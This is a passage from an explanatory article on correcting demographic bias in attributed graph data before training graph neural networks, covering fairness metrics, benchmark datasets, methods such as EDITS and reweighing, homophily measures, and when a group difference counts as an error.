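# Correcting bias in graph data before training: methods and limits

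## Graph data about people, and the case for correcting it before training

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). Much of the data that companies and public bodies hold about people has this form. A social network keeps a profile for each user and a list of who is friends with whom, and a bank can link clients whose accounts look alike. Computer scientists call such a graph an attributed network because each node has a list of recorded values, called node features, as well as edges.

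Developers train models on attributed networks to predict things about the people in them, such as whether a client will repay a loan. Where the data differ between men and women, or between ethnic groups, the predictions often differ too, sometimes for reasons nobody would defend. Pre-processing is an attempt to correct this by altering the features, the edges or both before training the model.

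### A network of bank clients

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) builds an attributed network from the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. Each client has 27 features, including gender and loan size. An edge joins two clients whose credit accounts are similar, and the average client has about 44 edges. The task is to classify clients as good or bad credit risks. Gender is the sensitive attribute, a group membership that should not affect the decision.

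This data is stored in three objects. The feature matrix X has one row per client and one column per feature, so it is 1,000 by 27. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each client, with a 1 where an edge joins two clients and a 0 elsewhere. The list S records each client's gender as 0 or 1.

In this dataset gender is also a column of X, but deleting that column is not enough to remove gender from the data. A model may still be able to partly infer it from proxy features among the other columns, or from the edges if clients mostly link to others of their own gender.

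### What a model does with the edges

The usual model for such data is a graph neural network, or GNN. For each node it builds a list of numbers, the node's representation, which starts out as the node's row of X. The model then updates the representations in rounds of message passing. In one round it adds up the representations of a node's neighbours, combines the total with the node's own representation, and puts the result through a fixed non-linear function. One common version, which Agarwal and colleagues use, is:

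h′(v) = σ( W₁ h(v) + W₂ Σ h(u) ), summing over all neighbours u of v

Here h(v) is the node's representation before the round and h′(v) is its representation afterwards. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the model learns in training, and σ is the non-linear function. After two rounds, a node's representation also reflects its neighbours' neighbours.

A toy example shows why this matters for fairness. Suppose the only feature is savings, in thousands of euros, and each round averages a client's own value with the mean of the neighbours' values. A woman with savings of 4 whose neighbours have 1, 2 and 3 ends the round at 3. If her neighbours had 7, 8 and 9, she would end it at 6 with the same savings of her own. If most edges join people of the same gender, and women in the data have lower savings on average, message passing pulls each woman towards the women's average and each man towards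 the men's. The share of edges that join two people of the same sensitive group is called the graph's sensitive homophily.

### Two measures of unfair predictions

Researchers mostly judge the fairness of a finished model by two numbers. Write y for a person's true label, ŷ for the model's prediction and s for the sensitive group, each either 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

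ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

Take eight invented loan clients, where a positive prediction means that the bank approves the loan.

| Client | Gender | Repays (y) | Approved (ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 1 | 1 |
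| 2 | man | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | man | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | man | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | woman | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | woman | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | woman | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | woman | 0 | 0 |

The model approves three of the four men and two of the four women, so ΔSP is 75% minus 50%, or 25 percentage points. Among the clients who repay, it approves both men but only two of the three women. ΔEO is therefore 100% minus 67%, about 33 points.

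A flawless model, whose predictions match the repayment column exactly, would have a ΔEO of zero. But it would approve two men and three women, so ΔSP would again be 25 points. The gap would now favour the women, which the absolute value in the formula hides. The model could bring ΔSP to zero only by making a mistake, either refusing a woman who would repay or approving a man who would not.

ΔEO has its own weakness because it treats the recorded labels as correct. If prejudiced loan officers or judges produced those labels, a model can get a perfect score of zero while copying their prejudice.

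### Five datasets that recur

Most of the evidence on graph pre-processing comes from a small stock of datasets, and five of them come up again and again.

| Dataset | People | Edges | Sensitive attribute | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 22,242 | gender | good or bad credit risk |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | age (up to 25, or over) | default on a card payment |
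| Recidivism | 18,876 | 321,308 | race (Black or white) | bail or no bail |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 882,765 | region | field of work |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 | region | field of work |

German is the bank network described above. Credit covers credit-card users and includes their education, credit history and patterns of spending and payment. Recidivism, which some papers call Bail, covers defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, and includes their criminal records and demographic details. Pokec-z contains 2012 profiles from Pokec, a Slovak social network, for users in two large regions of one province. Pokec-n is a similar sample from another province.

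Dai and Wang (2020) drew the two Pokec samples in *Say No to the Discrimination*, and the edges in both are real friendships between users. Agarwal and colleagues built the other three graphs from ordinary tables by linking people with similar features. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that on those three graphs a model that ignores the edges does about as well as one that uses them. Copies of a dataset also vary. Qian and colleagues count 617,958 edges in Pokec-z, far fewer than Dai and Wang do, so two papers that name the same dataset may not have used exactly the same graph.

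Some evidence from Pokec supports the worry about message passing. By Dai and Wang's counts, about 95% of the edges in Pokec-z join two users from the same region. In 2020 they compared a plain neural network that used only the features with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN that also used the edges. The GCN was more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, but its ΔSP was 9.9 points against 3.8, and its ΔEO was 9.1 points against 2.2.

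When Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024, they found a smaller effect in the same direction. ΔSP rose from 2.8 to 4.8 points and ΔEO from 1.9 to 5.1. The effect may be smaller partly because their procedure considers fairness when choosing which version of each model to test. Edges do not always worsen every measure. On a network of 403 professional basketball players, Qian and colleagues found that ΔSP fell from 4.0 points without the edges to 2.0 with them, although ΔEO rose.

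### Before, during or after training

Developers can correct bias before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes X, A or both and leaves the training procedure alone. In-processing changes the training procedure. For example, Dai and Wang's FairGNN trains a second network, an adversary, to predict each person's sensitive attribute from the GNN's representation, while training the GNN to make those predictions fail. Post-processing leaves the data and training unchanged and adjusts the model's outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

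The survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field in this way and adds a class of hybrid methods that combine several stages. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) and *FairGC* (2026) still contrast pre-processing with in-processing.

Some in-processing methods also alter the graph, so the line between them and pre-processing is less clear than the names suggest. Agarwal and colleagues proposed one called NIFTY. In each round of training, it makes altered copies of the graph by dropping a few edges at random, adding noise to the features or flipping a person's gender. It then trains the GNN to give the same person nearly the same representation in each copy.

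Such cases can usually be settled by asking whether someone could hand over the corrected graph before anybody has chosen the final model. NIFTY fails this test because its altered copies of the graph exist only to train one particular GNN, and FairGNN fails because it produces a trained classifier. EDITS, introduced by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), passes. They required the correction to be "independent of any specific GNNs", and the method outputs a new X and a new A, on which they then trained three different kinds of GNN. EDITS does train small neural networks to estimate how far apart the groups are, but nobody who receives the corrected graph needs them.

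A correction designed to be independent of the model can still depend on it in use. Every correction has settings that control how much it changes the data. If an analyst chooses them by training the intended model and measuring its ΔSP, that model's results shape the corrected graph. Dong and colleagues avoided this by tuning EDITS only on measures of bias in the data.

### The same idea on ordinary tables

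Pre-processing for fairness is older than its use on graphs. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, worked on tables with one row per person and no edges. In their running example, an employer hired four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points.

One of their remedies, which they call massaging, changes labels. A simple classifier first scores every applicant's chance of being hired. The method then relabels the highest-scoring rejected woman as hired and the lowest-scoring hired man as rejected. In the example, one swap is enough to equalize the groups, with three of five people hired in each. Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small.

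The other remedy, reweighing, keeps every label unchanged and gives each row a weight. The weight is the share of people expected to have that row's gender and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants got the job, so the expected share of hired women is 30%. Their actual share is 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get a weight of 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2.

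Kamiran and Calders also tested deleting only the sensitive column. On US census data, where the task was to predict high income, a decision tree had a gap of 16.5 points between men and women with the column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9. A fuller correction, which duplicates and removes borderline rows, reduced the gap on the US data to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

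Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, at least as measured against the recorded labels. They proved that, starting from a perfect classifier, each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point equal to the smaller group's share of the population, which is half a point when the groups are the same size. The eight loan clients above fit this rule, since one mistake lowers accuracy by 12.5 points and removes a gap of 25 points.

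Graphs make the task harder in two ways. First, message passing carries a change in one person's data to their neighbours, whereas changing one row of a table leaves the other rows as they were. Second, the correction can alter the data used for testing as well as training. Kamiran and Calders changed only the training rows and tested on untouched ones, but EDITS changes the whole network, including the data of people whose labels the model will later have to predict.

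### The argument in four premises

Pre-processing appeals most to people who hold data that several models will use. Dong and colleagues stress that different applications use different GNNs, so developers would otherwise have to fit and tune a fairness method for each one. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly, in *Representation Bias in Data*, that a dataset is a product in its own right as well as an input to a model. A bank or a statistics office that releases a graph has little control over what others train on it, so correcting the graph may be its only chance to address bias.

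1. Data holders ought to correct some of the group differences in their data.
2. They can measure those differences before anyone has chosen a model.
3. Reducing the differences makes later models fairer.
4. The cost in useful information is acceptable.

No measurement can settle which differences should be corrected. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether a client's family would help with a mortgage in hard times. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, ethnicity predicts real risk, and using it makes the bank's model more accurate. They still consider using it ethically and legally unacceptable. Anyone who thinks a correction should only remove errors from the record would have to disagree.

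Measuring the differences requires a measure of how far apart two groups are. Dong and colleagues define two that don't involve a GNN, one for the features as recorded and one for the features after propagation along the edges. Measuring the differences also requires the list S, which may be harder to get. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public, and they designed FairGNN for networks where few people's sensitive attributes are known. EDITS, by contrast, needs a group label for every node.

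The case for correcting data before training depends mostly on the assumption that cleaner data leads to fairer models. Kamiran and Calders proposed this as likely and then tested it. Dong and colleagues reason that if the two groups' values have similar distributions both before and after message passing, a GNN's representations, and therefore its predictions, will tend to be similar across the groups. This is hard to dispute if no feature or combination of features differs between the groups. The argument is much weaker if a small difference remains, because training picks up whatever helps to predict the labels, and the model can rely heavily on that difference if it helps. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

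How much a loss of information matters depends on the task. Correcting a graph early has the advantage that nobody needs to have chosen the model yet, but often nobody has chosen the task either, so whoever makes the correction has to decide what to remove without knowing what later users will need. For example, someone cleaning a credit dataset might remove occupation because it looks like little more than a proxy for gender, when a later user needs it to predict unemployment.

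## What counts as bias in features and in edges

Dong and colleagues define bias separately for features and edges. A network has what they call attribute bias if the values of any feature have different distributions in the two sensitive groups. It has structural bias if the distributions differ after the values have passed along the edges, as in message passing.

Nearly every real network is biased under these definitions, because two groups of people almost never have exactly the same distribution of anything. In practice the size of the difference matters, so EDITS has to measure it.

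### Comparing the groups one feature at a time

Dong and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. For two groups of the same size, it is the average gap between their values when both groups are sorted and paired in order. If three men have savings of 0, 4 and 8 and three women each have 4, the gaps are 4, 0 and 4, so the distance is 2.67. Both groups have a mean of 4, so comparing averages would show no difference.

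The measure of feature bias is the average of this distance over all the features:

b_attr = (1/M) Σ W( X⁰ₘ , X¹ₘ ), summing over the features m = 1 to M

M is the number of features, X⁰ₘ and X¹ₘ are the values of feature m in groups 0 and 1, and W is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Dong and colleagues first put the features on a common scale, because otherwise a feature measured in euros could outweigh one measured in years.

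Because b_attr is an average over features, a large gender difference in one of German's 27 features can produce the same value as a slight difference in all of them. The formula also measures each feature separately, so b_attr is zero when the groups differ only in combinations of features.

### Comparing them again after propagation

For structural bias, Dong and colleagues multiply the features by a propagation matrix, M_H, and then take the same average distance:

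P = α A_norm + (1 − α) I

M_H = β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H

R = M_H X_norm

b_stru = (1/M) Σ W( R⁰ₘ , R¹ₘ ), summing over the features m = 1 to M

A_norm is the adjacency matrix with each 1 replaced by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of connections held by the two people the edge joins. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every value unchanged. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbours get relative to the person's own value, and Dong and colleagues use 0.5. P carries values one step along the edges, P² carries them two steps, and H is the largest number of steps. The weights β₁ to β_H usually fall with distance, so close neighbours count most. X_norm is the rescaled feature matrix, and each row of R holds the mixture of values that reaches one person. R⁰ₘ and R¹ₘ are the two groups' values in column m of R.

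Dong and colleagues found that b_stru was larger than b_attr on all six real networks they measured. In thousandths, b_stru was 10.4 and b_attr was 6.33 on German, and they were 0.83 and 0.43 on Pokec-z. This comparison can't establish that the edges amplify the differences, because doubling every β would double b_stru without changing any edges.

### Two synthetic networks

Dong and colleagues built two networks to show that a group difference can come from either features or edges. Each network has 1,000 people, half men and half women, and each person has two features besides gender.

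In the first network, gender affects the features but not the edges. Values are normally distributed with a mean of −1.5 for women and 1.5 for men, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Any two people have a 0.2% chance of sharing an edge, so the average person has about two neighbours. Propagation brought the two groups' distributions closer together. Neighbours are as likely to be men as women, so their values cancel out on average, and only each person's own value keeps the groups apart. If propagation were a plain average of each person with their neighbours, it would cut the gap between the group means from 3 to about 1.3.

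In the second network, men's and women's features come from the same distribution, with a mean of 0. Dong and colleagues ranked everyone by the sum of their two feature values. They put a set number of the highest-ranked men in one community and the same number of the lowest-ranked women in another, with a 5% chance of an edge between any two members of the same community. Everyone else formed a third community, with a 1% chance of an edge between any two members and a 0.02% chance of an edge between a member and someone in either of the other communities. Propagation then made the men's and women's feature distributions differ. The high-ranked men's values mixed with each other and stayed high, and the low-ranked women's values likewise stayed low. The remaining men's values, which had offset those of the high-ranked men, mixed with the remaining women's and moved towards the middle.

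Dong and colleagues call the first network's structure unbiased because a person's gender does not affect who their neighbours are. By their formal definition, however, the network has structural bias, since the groups still differ after propagation. A high b_stru can therefore come from the features alone.

### Six people, worked by hand

A graph of six people is enough to show how edges can create a difference between two groups. Groups A and B each have three members, with values of 0, 4 and 8. The only edges link the person with 8 to the other two members in A, and the person with 0 to the other two in B. In each round, each person's value becomes the average of their own value and their neighbours' values.

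| Rounds | Group A | Group B | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 6, 4 | 4, 2, 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 4.67 | 3.33, 3, 4 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.33, 4.83, 4.56 | 3.44, 3.17, 3.67 | 1.15 |

Feature bias is zero at the start. After one round of averaging, the sorted values are 4, 4, 6 in A and 2, 4, 4 in B. The gaps are 2, 0 and 2, so the distance, which is their mean, is 1.33. This figure depends on how the averaging weights people. For example, one step with the EDITS matrix, using α = 0.5 and β₁ = 1 on the unscaled values, gives 0.94.

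The distance is smaller after three rounds than after one, yet the groups are easier to tell apart. After one round, two people in each group have the value 4. After three, everyone in A is above 4 and everyone in B is below it, so a model could identify the group perfectly with a single cut-off. If the averaging went on forever, everyone in A would end at 4.57 and everyone in B at 3.43.

### Sensitive homophily

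Sensitive homophily, the share of edges that connect nodes in the same group, is a simpler way to describe the edges. All four edges in the six-person graph connect people in the same group, so its sensitive homophily is 1.0.

Homophily would also be 1.0 if the person with 8 were at the centre in each group. Averaging would then give A and B identical values, and the structural bias would be zero. Homophily can't distinguish the two graphs because it doesn't depend on the features. Real data can also combine high homophily with low structural bias. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *FMP* that 95.3% of the edges in Pokec-n stay within a region, but Dong and colleagues measured a b_stru of only 1.03 thousandths there, about a tenth of German's.

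High homophily still matters when the features differ to begin with. Averaging brings the two group means closer together, which makes the groups harder to tell apart, but it also reduces the spread within each group, which makes them easier to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues worked out which effect wins in a random graph whose features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. They proved that averaging raises an upper limit on how much the values reveal about group membership if

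g² z > 1

where g is the fraction of the gap between the means that survives, and z is roughly the number of people in each average (the smaller figure, if the groups differ). Take two groups of equal size, and suppose each person has eight neighbours, so that z is 9. The condition then holds whenever homophily is above 62.5%. With more neighbours the threshold is lower, so message passing can make groups easier to identify even in a fairly mixed network.

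Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) point out in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that homophily also depends on the sizes of the groups. If edges are independent of group membership, about 50% of them will join people of the same group when there are two groups of equal size, but about 82% will when one group makes up 90% of the population. A homophily of 80% could therefore indicate strong separation or none. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the chance of an edge between two people of the same group by the chance of an edge between two people of different groups. If edges are independent of group membership, this ratio is 1 whatever the group sizes.

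A single homophily figure for the whole network can also hide differences between the groups. Suppose one network has 90 edges within the majority and 10 between the groups, and another has 70 within the majority, 20 within the minority and 10 between them. Homophily is 90% in both, but members of the minority link only to the majority in the first network, while 80% of their links in the second are to each other. For this reason, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) varies majority and minority homophily separately in its synthetic graphs.

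### Looking further than the nearest neighbours

*Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) notes that most measures of bias in edges consider only direct connections. EDITS is an exception, but Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, object that it merges several distances into one number. They measure each distance separately. For two groups A and B, their structural bias at k steps is

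NB⁽ᵏ⁾ = | φ⁽ᵏ⁾(A→A) − φ⁽ᵏ⁾(B→A) |

φ⁽ᵏ⁾(A→A) is the share of the people exactly k steps away from a member of A who also belong to A, averaged over all members of A. φ⁽ᵏ⁾(B→A) is the share of people belonging to A at the same distance from a member of B, averaged over all members of B.

This measure gives every person equal weight, whereas homophily gives every edge equal weight. In one of the paper's examples, a blue person at the centre of a star is linked to eight blue people and four red ones. A third of the edges cross between the groups, but everyone else, red or blue, has the central blue person as their only neighbour, so NB⁽¹⁾ is only 0.04.

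On the real networks they present, the bias was largest at one step, but a network of political blogs also had a marked bias at four steps. That supports reporting the distances separately, at least for diagnosis. Combining them, as EDITS does, is also reasonable, because a GNN with several rounds of message passing combines them too. NB⁽ᵏ⁾ doesn't use feature values, so, like homophily, it can't distinguish the six-person graph from the harmless version with an 8 at both centres.

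In *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025) use edge counts to bound how strongly the features can correlate with the sensitive attribute after one round of averaging. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the larger of two quantities, α₁ and α₂. The first is α₁ = |1 − c₀ − c₁|, where c₀ and c₁ are the shares of people in each group who have at least one edge to the other group. In their copy of Pokec-z, the shares are 9.7% and 16.5%, so α₁ is about 0.74. The second, α₂, depends on the highest proportion of cross-group edges that any one person has in each group. A low bound is reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret, because α₁ is 1 both when nobody has a cross-group edge and when everybody does.

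A result from Dong and colleagues helps explain more generally which group differences survive message passing. They proved that, for suitable settings, multiplying by M_H acts as a low-pass filter, which weakens patterns that change sharply from neighbour to neighbour and largely preserves those that change slowly. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, start from the same idea and argue that the danger lies in slowly changing patterns that line up with the sensitive attribute. In the six-person graph, an extreme case, the pattern "high in A, low in B" doesn't change across any edge, so no amount of averaging can remove it.

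### Distance correlation

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007) introduced it, and Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, apply it to graph data. For every pair of people k and l, take the distance between their features. Subtract k's average distance to everyone and l's average distance to everyone, then add the average over all pairs. Call the result uₖₗ. Do the same with the sensitive attribute, where the distance is 0 for two people of the same group and 1 otherwise, and call that result vₖₗ. For n people:

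dCov²(X, S) = (1/n²) Σ uₖₗ vₖₗ, summing over all pairs k, l

dCor²(X, S) = dCov²(X, S) / √( dCov²(X, X) · dCov²(S, S) )

The result is high when people from different groups tend to be further apart than people from the same group. It lies between 0 and 1, and for whole distributions it is zero only if the features and the sensitive attribute are independent. Because the distances can cover all the features at once, the measure can detect differences in combinations of features that b_attr misses. It can also handle several sensitive attributes together.

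In the six-person graph, dCor² between value and group is 0 at the start, then 0.28, 0.62 and 0.93 after one, two and three rounds. dCor² keeps rising while the Wasserstein distance falls from its peak, because dCor² accounts for how little the values vary within each group. This matters for a GNN because its weights can magnify a small but consistent difference. Unlike dCor², the Wasserstein distance preserves the size of the gap in the feature's own units. Song and Palanisamy also criticize the Wasserstein distance as sensitive to outliers. In a group of 500, one client with an extra five million euros can add 10,000 euros to it.

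Distance correlation on the original features does not account for the edges, so Song and Palanisamy also report homophily. They made four synthetic datasets in which each person had two sensitive attributes, one main and one secondary, and trained a two-layer GNN on each dataset. All figures below are percentages, and the distance correlations are squared.

| Features | Edges | Distance correlation, features | Homophily, main | ΔSP, main | ΔSP, secondary | Distance correlation, predictions |
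|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biased | debiased | 72.7 | 65.2 | 15.4 | 29.2 | 26.8 |
| debiased | biased | 4.5 | 79.7 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| biased | biased | 72.7 | 79.7 | 35.8 | 11.6 | 27.5 |
| debiased | debiased | 4.5 | 65.2 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 12.6 |

Whether features or edges contribute more bias depends on the measure, even in data made for this comparison. Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from the features, and the last column, which treats both sensitive attributes together, supports this. For the main attribute alone, however, biased edges raised ΔSP from 10.5 to 35.9, while biased features raised it only to 15.4.

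### Biased labels, rare groups and unequal connections

Data can have ideal values on all these measures and still be unfair. Song and Palanisamy mention that, for many diseases, doctors treat men more extensively than women with equally severe symptoms. If hospital records had the same distribution of symptoms for men and women, and edges that ignored gender, they would have no feature bias or structural bias, but the labels recording who received treatment would still reflect the doctors' prejudice. A model trained on these records would recommend treatment equally often for men and women if the data contained no trace of gender, but with even a faint trace it could learn the prejudice from the labels.

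Measures that compare features with group membership can miss bias caused by under-representation, because they don't account for how a feature relates to the label. Suppose only 30 of a bank's 1,000 clients are women, and employment gaps are equally common among women and men but are a sign of likely default only for men. The feature has the same distribution in both groups, so its b_attr is zero, but a model trained mostly on men will overestimate the default risk of women with gaps.

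On a graph, a person's neighbourhood can also be rare. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) studied people whose neighbours' labels matched their own unusually often or unusually rarely. (This is homophily in the labels, not in the sensitive attribute.) When neighbourhoods in the test data differed from those in training, unfairness between sensitive groups rose by up to 24% on real datasets. A model can therefore perform badly on a large group if neighbourhoods like theirs were rare in the training data.

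People also differ in how many connections they have. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) reports that GNNs predict a document's topic better when it has many links. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) measures degree bias by how much the average prediction error varies with the number of connections, without reference to any sensitive group. Degree bias and bias against a sensitive group overlap if, say, recent immigrants have fewer connections than other users of a network.

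This is hard to separate from structural bias as EDITS measures it. If all six people in the earlier example have the value 1, A's edges stay the same, and everyone in B is linked to everyone else in B, plain averaging changes nothing. One step with the EDITS matrix, again without rescaling, gives 1.21 to the person at the centre of A, 0.85 to the other two and 1 to everyone in B. The Wasserstein distance between the groups rises from 0 to 0.17.

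Other differences in position may also matter. *Structural Group Unfairness* (2023) compares groups by effective resistance, which is low for people whom information can easily reach through the network. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such properties explain beyond homophily. The study generated 1,024 synthetic networks for each of three settings (political opinion, friendship and scientific collaboration) and trained models to recommend new links. A set of structural measures explained more than 90% of the variation in the fairness of ordinary models. Assortativity, a standard measure of homophily, accounted for 81% to 97% of that explained variation on its own.

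A further test, which included methods designed for fairness, held assortativity constant. Differences between groups in the distribution of connections, the mix of neighbours and the flow of information were still associated with larger statistical parity gaps. For equal opportunity, the direction of the relationship varied with the model and the setting. Homophily is a good first indicator of bias in link recommendation, but one group can still be at a disadvantage in a network with low homophily.

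## When a group difference is an error to correct

Suppose a bank's records show lower savings for women than for men. The women may really have less money, or the bank may have entered couples' joint savings under the husband's name. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' recorded savings would be the same either way. Anyone correcting the records therefore needs a view about how the difference arose.

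### Real qualities and recorded values

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which someone would ideally base a decision (the construct space) from the measurements that stand in for them (the observed space). A college may care about intelligence but have only IQ scores, and an employer may care how well applicants know the job but have only their years of experience. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this framework and gives a lending example, in which the debt-to-credit ratio stands in for frugality. Labels have the same problem, since a bank wants to predict creditworthiness but records defaults.

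Nobody can observe the real qualities directly, so Friedler and colleagues argue that any claim of fairness rests on an assumption about them. One common assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record is faithful. For every two people p and q, the recorded difference between them nearly matches the real one:

| d(p, q) − d̂(p, q) | ≤ ε

Here d is the real difference, d̂ is the recorded difference and ε is a small number such as 0.01.

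The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike underneath, whatever the record shows. For any two groups Gᵢ and Gⱼ, the real qualities have nearly the same distribution:

W(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) < ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, as in EDITS, but here it compares unobserved values. Both assumptions can hold if the groups are also similar in the recorded data. If the groups differ there, the assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out.

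Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be read as a rule about how to treat people. Someone may accept that one group has lower savings or worse exam results, but believe that circumstances outside its members' control caused the difference and want decisions to ignore it. On this reading, the correction may deliberately change accurate data.

The right assumption also depends on the task. A college that wants to admit the highest achievers at 18 may treat exam results as accurate, while one looking for innate potential may treat them as distorted by the schools that applicants attended. Someone who corrects the data before anyone has chosen a task therefore can't tell which assumption will fit.

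### What each assumption implies for repair

Suppose six invented clients each have a recorded reliability score. The three men have 4, 6 and 8, which are their real values, and the three women have 2, 4 and 6. Adding 2 to each woman's score makes the two distributions identical. Whether this corrects an error depends on the women's real values.

| Women's real values | Error if the bank changes nothing | Error after adding 2 |
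|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (faithful record) | none | 2 too high |
| 4, 6, 8 (groups alike) | 2 too low | none |
| 3, 5, 7 (real gap, exaggerated) | 1 too low | 1 too high |

The bank sees the same six scores in every row, so no measure of bias calculated from them can show which row is true. If the bank leaves the data alone, it is also assuming that a particular row is true.

Friedler and colleagues derive a general version of this result. If the record is faithful, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and equalizing outcomes between groups is unfair. If the groups are alike but the record makes them look different, relying on individual records discriminates, and equalizing outcomes avoids this. In the last row of the table, equalizing outcomes is unfair to the men, who really are somewhat more reliable in this example, and relying on the record is unfair to the women.

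They interpret the pre-processing methods of the time as attempts to reconstruct the real qualities on the assumption that the groups are alike. This also describes later methods, including EDITS, that make the groups' feature distributions more similar.

Even if the groups are alike, matching their distributions may not recover anyone's real value. Changing the women's scores from 2, 4 and 6 to 8, 6 and 4 would also reduce the Wasserstein distance to zero, but it would give the highest-scoring woman the lowest score. Adding 2 to each score preserves their order, which assumes that the record ranks the women correctly among themselves.

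Evidence about how people measured a feature can help show whether a group difference is an error. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. This casts doubt on verbal scores as a measure of those students' ability and is a reason to correct them, but it has no bearing on other features, such as recorded income. A data holder with 27 features may need to make 27 separate judgements, whereas b_attr counts a difference in any of them as bias.

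Some group differences come from who is in the data. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a survey of teenage drug use that covers only high-school students and so misses dropouts and home-schooled teenagers. If one group has more dropouts, the survey could misstate the difference between the groups even though every answer in it is true. To correct this, the researchers would need to survey the missing teenagers, or at least give more weight to respondents who resemble them, rather than alter the answers.

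### Why similar people share edges

Edges raise the same problem, because high sensitive homophily can have several causes. People may prefer friends like themselves, they may mostly meet people like themselves, or one group may exclude the other.

*Social capital II*, a 2022 study of Facebook friendships in the United States, examines why richer people have a larger share of rich friends than poorer people do. About half of this gap came from differences in exposure, or how many rich people each group met in places such as schools and religious congregations. The other half came from friending bias, a tendency to befriend people of one's own class more often than exposure alone would predict.

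However, friending bias reflects more than preference. It was higher in schools where more students took advanced or gifted classes, possibly because students at the same school may rarely have classes together. It was generally lower in smaller schools.

*Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks* examined 153 student networks. After controlling for other features of the networks, it found that students were 1.14 times as likely to name a peer as a friend if the two were of the same race, and 3.75 times as likely if they were of the same gender. The average network was 51% female, so a shortage of boys or girls probably doesn't explain the gender figure. But these figures cannot separate preference from exclusion, because a missing friendship looks the same in the data whether neither student wanted it or one turned the other down.

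The right way to handle homophily also depends on what an edge records. In a friendship network, deleting an edge removes a fact about two people. If the model is meant to suggest new friends, it may be right for it to learn users' own preferences. Edges that reflect only who shared a classroom are a weaker guide to those preferences, and a platform might reasonably want to suggest people from outside the classroom too.

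In a referral network, an edge means that one doctor has sent patients to another. Suppose a hospital uses this network to predict which surgeons to promote, and many doctors pass over women when they refer patients. Every recorded referral happened, but a model would treat the missing ones as evidence that the women are less skilled. The case for correction is strong here, although adding edges would mean recording referrals that nobody made.

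In the loan graphs, German and Credit, by contrast, an edge means only that two clients have similar records, not that one chose, met or excluded the other. Homophily in these graphs comes from the features and from the analyst's rule for what counts as similar. If the features are wrong, the natural remedy is to correct them and redraw the edges. The edges contain no further error to remove once the features are right and the rule is sensible.

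### The graph that would exist without gender

One way to decide which edges to correct is to ask what the network would look like if the sensitive attribute had played no part in forming it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, call this the bias-free graph. They assume that a network forms in two stages. People first connect according to general properties of the network, such as how many connections each person has. Their attributes, sensitive and otherwise, then redirect some of those connections. The probability of an edge between u and v is

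P(edge) = P_M(edge) × R(a)

P_M is the probability from the first stage, and a is the combination of attributes that u and v have, such as "male engineer and female nurse". R measures how far this combination raises or lowers the chance of an edge:

R(a) = (share of edges with combination a) / (share of all pairs with combination a)

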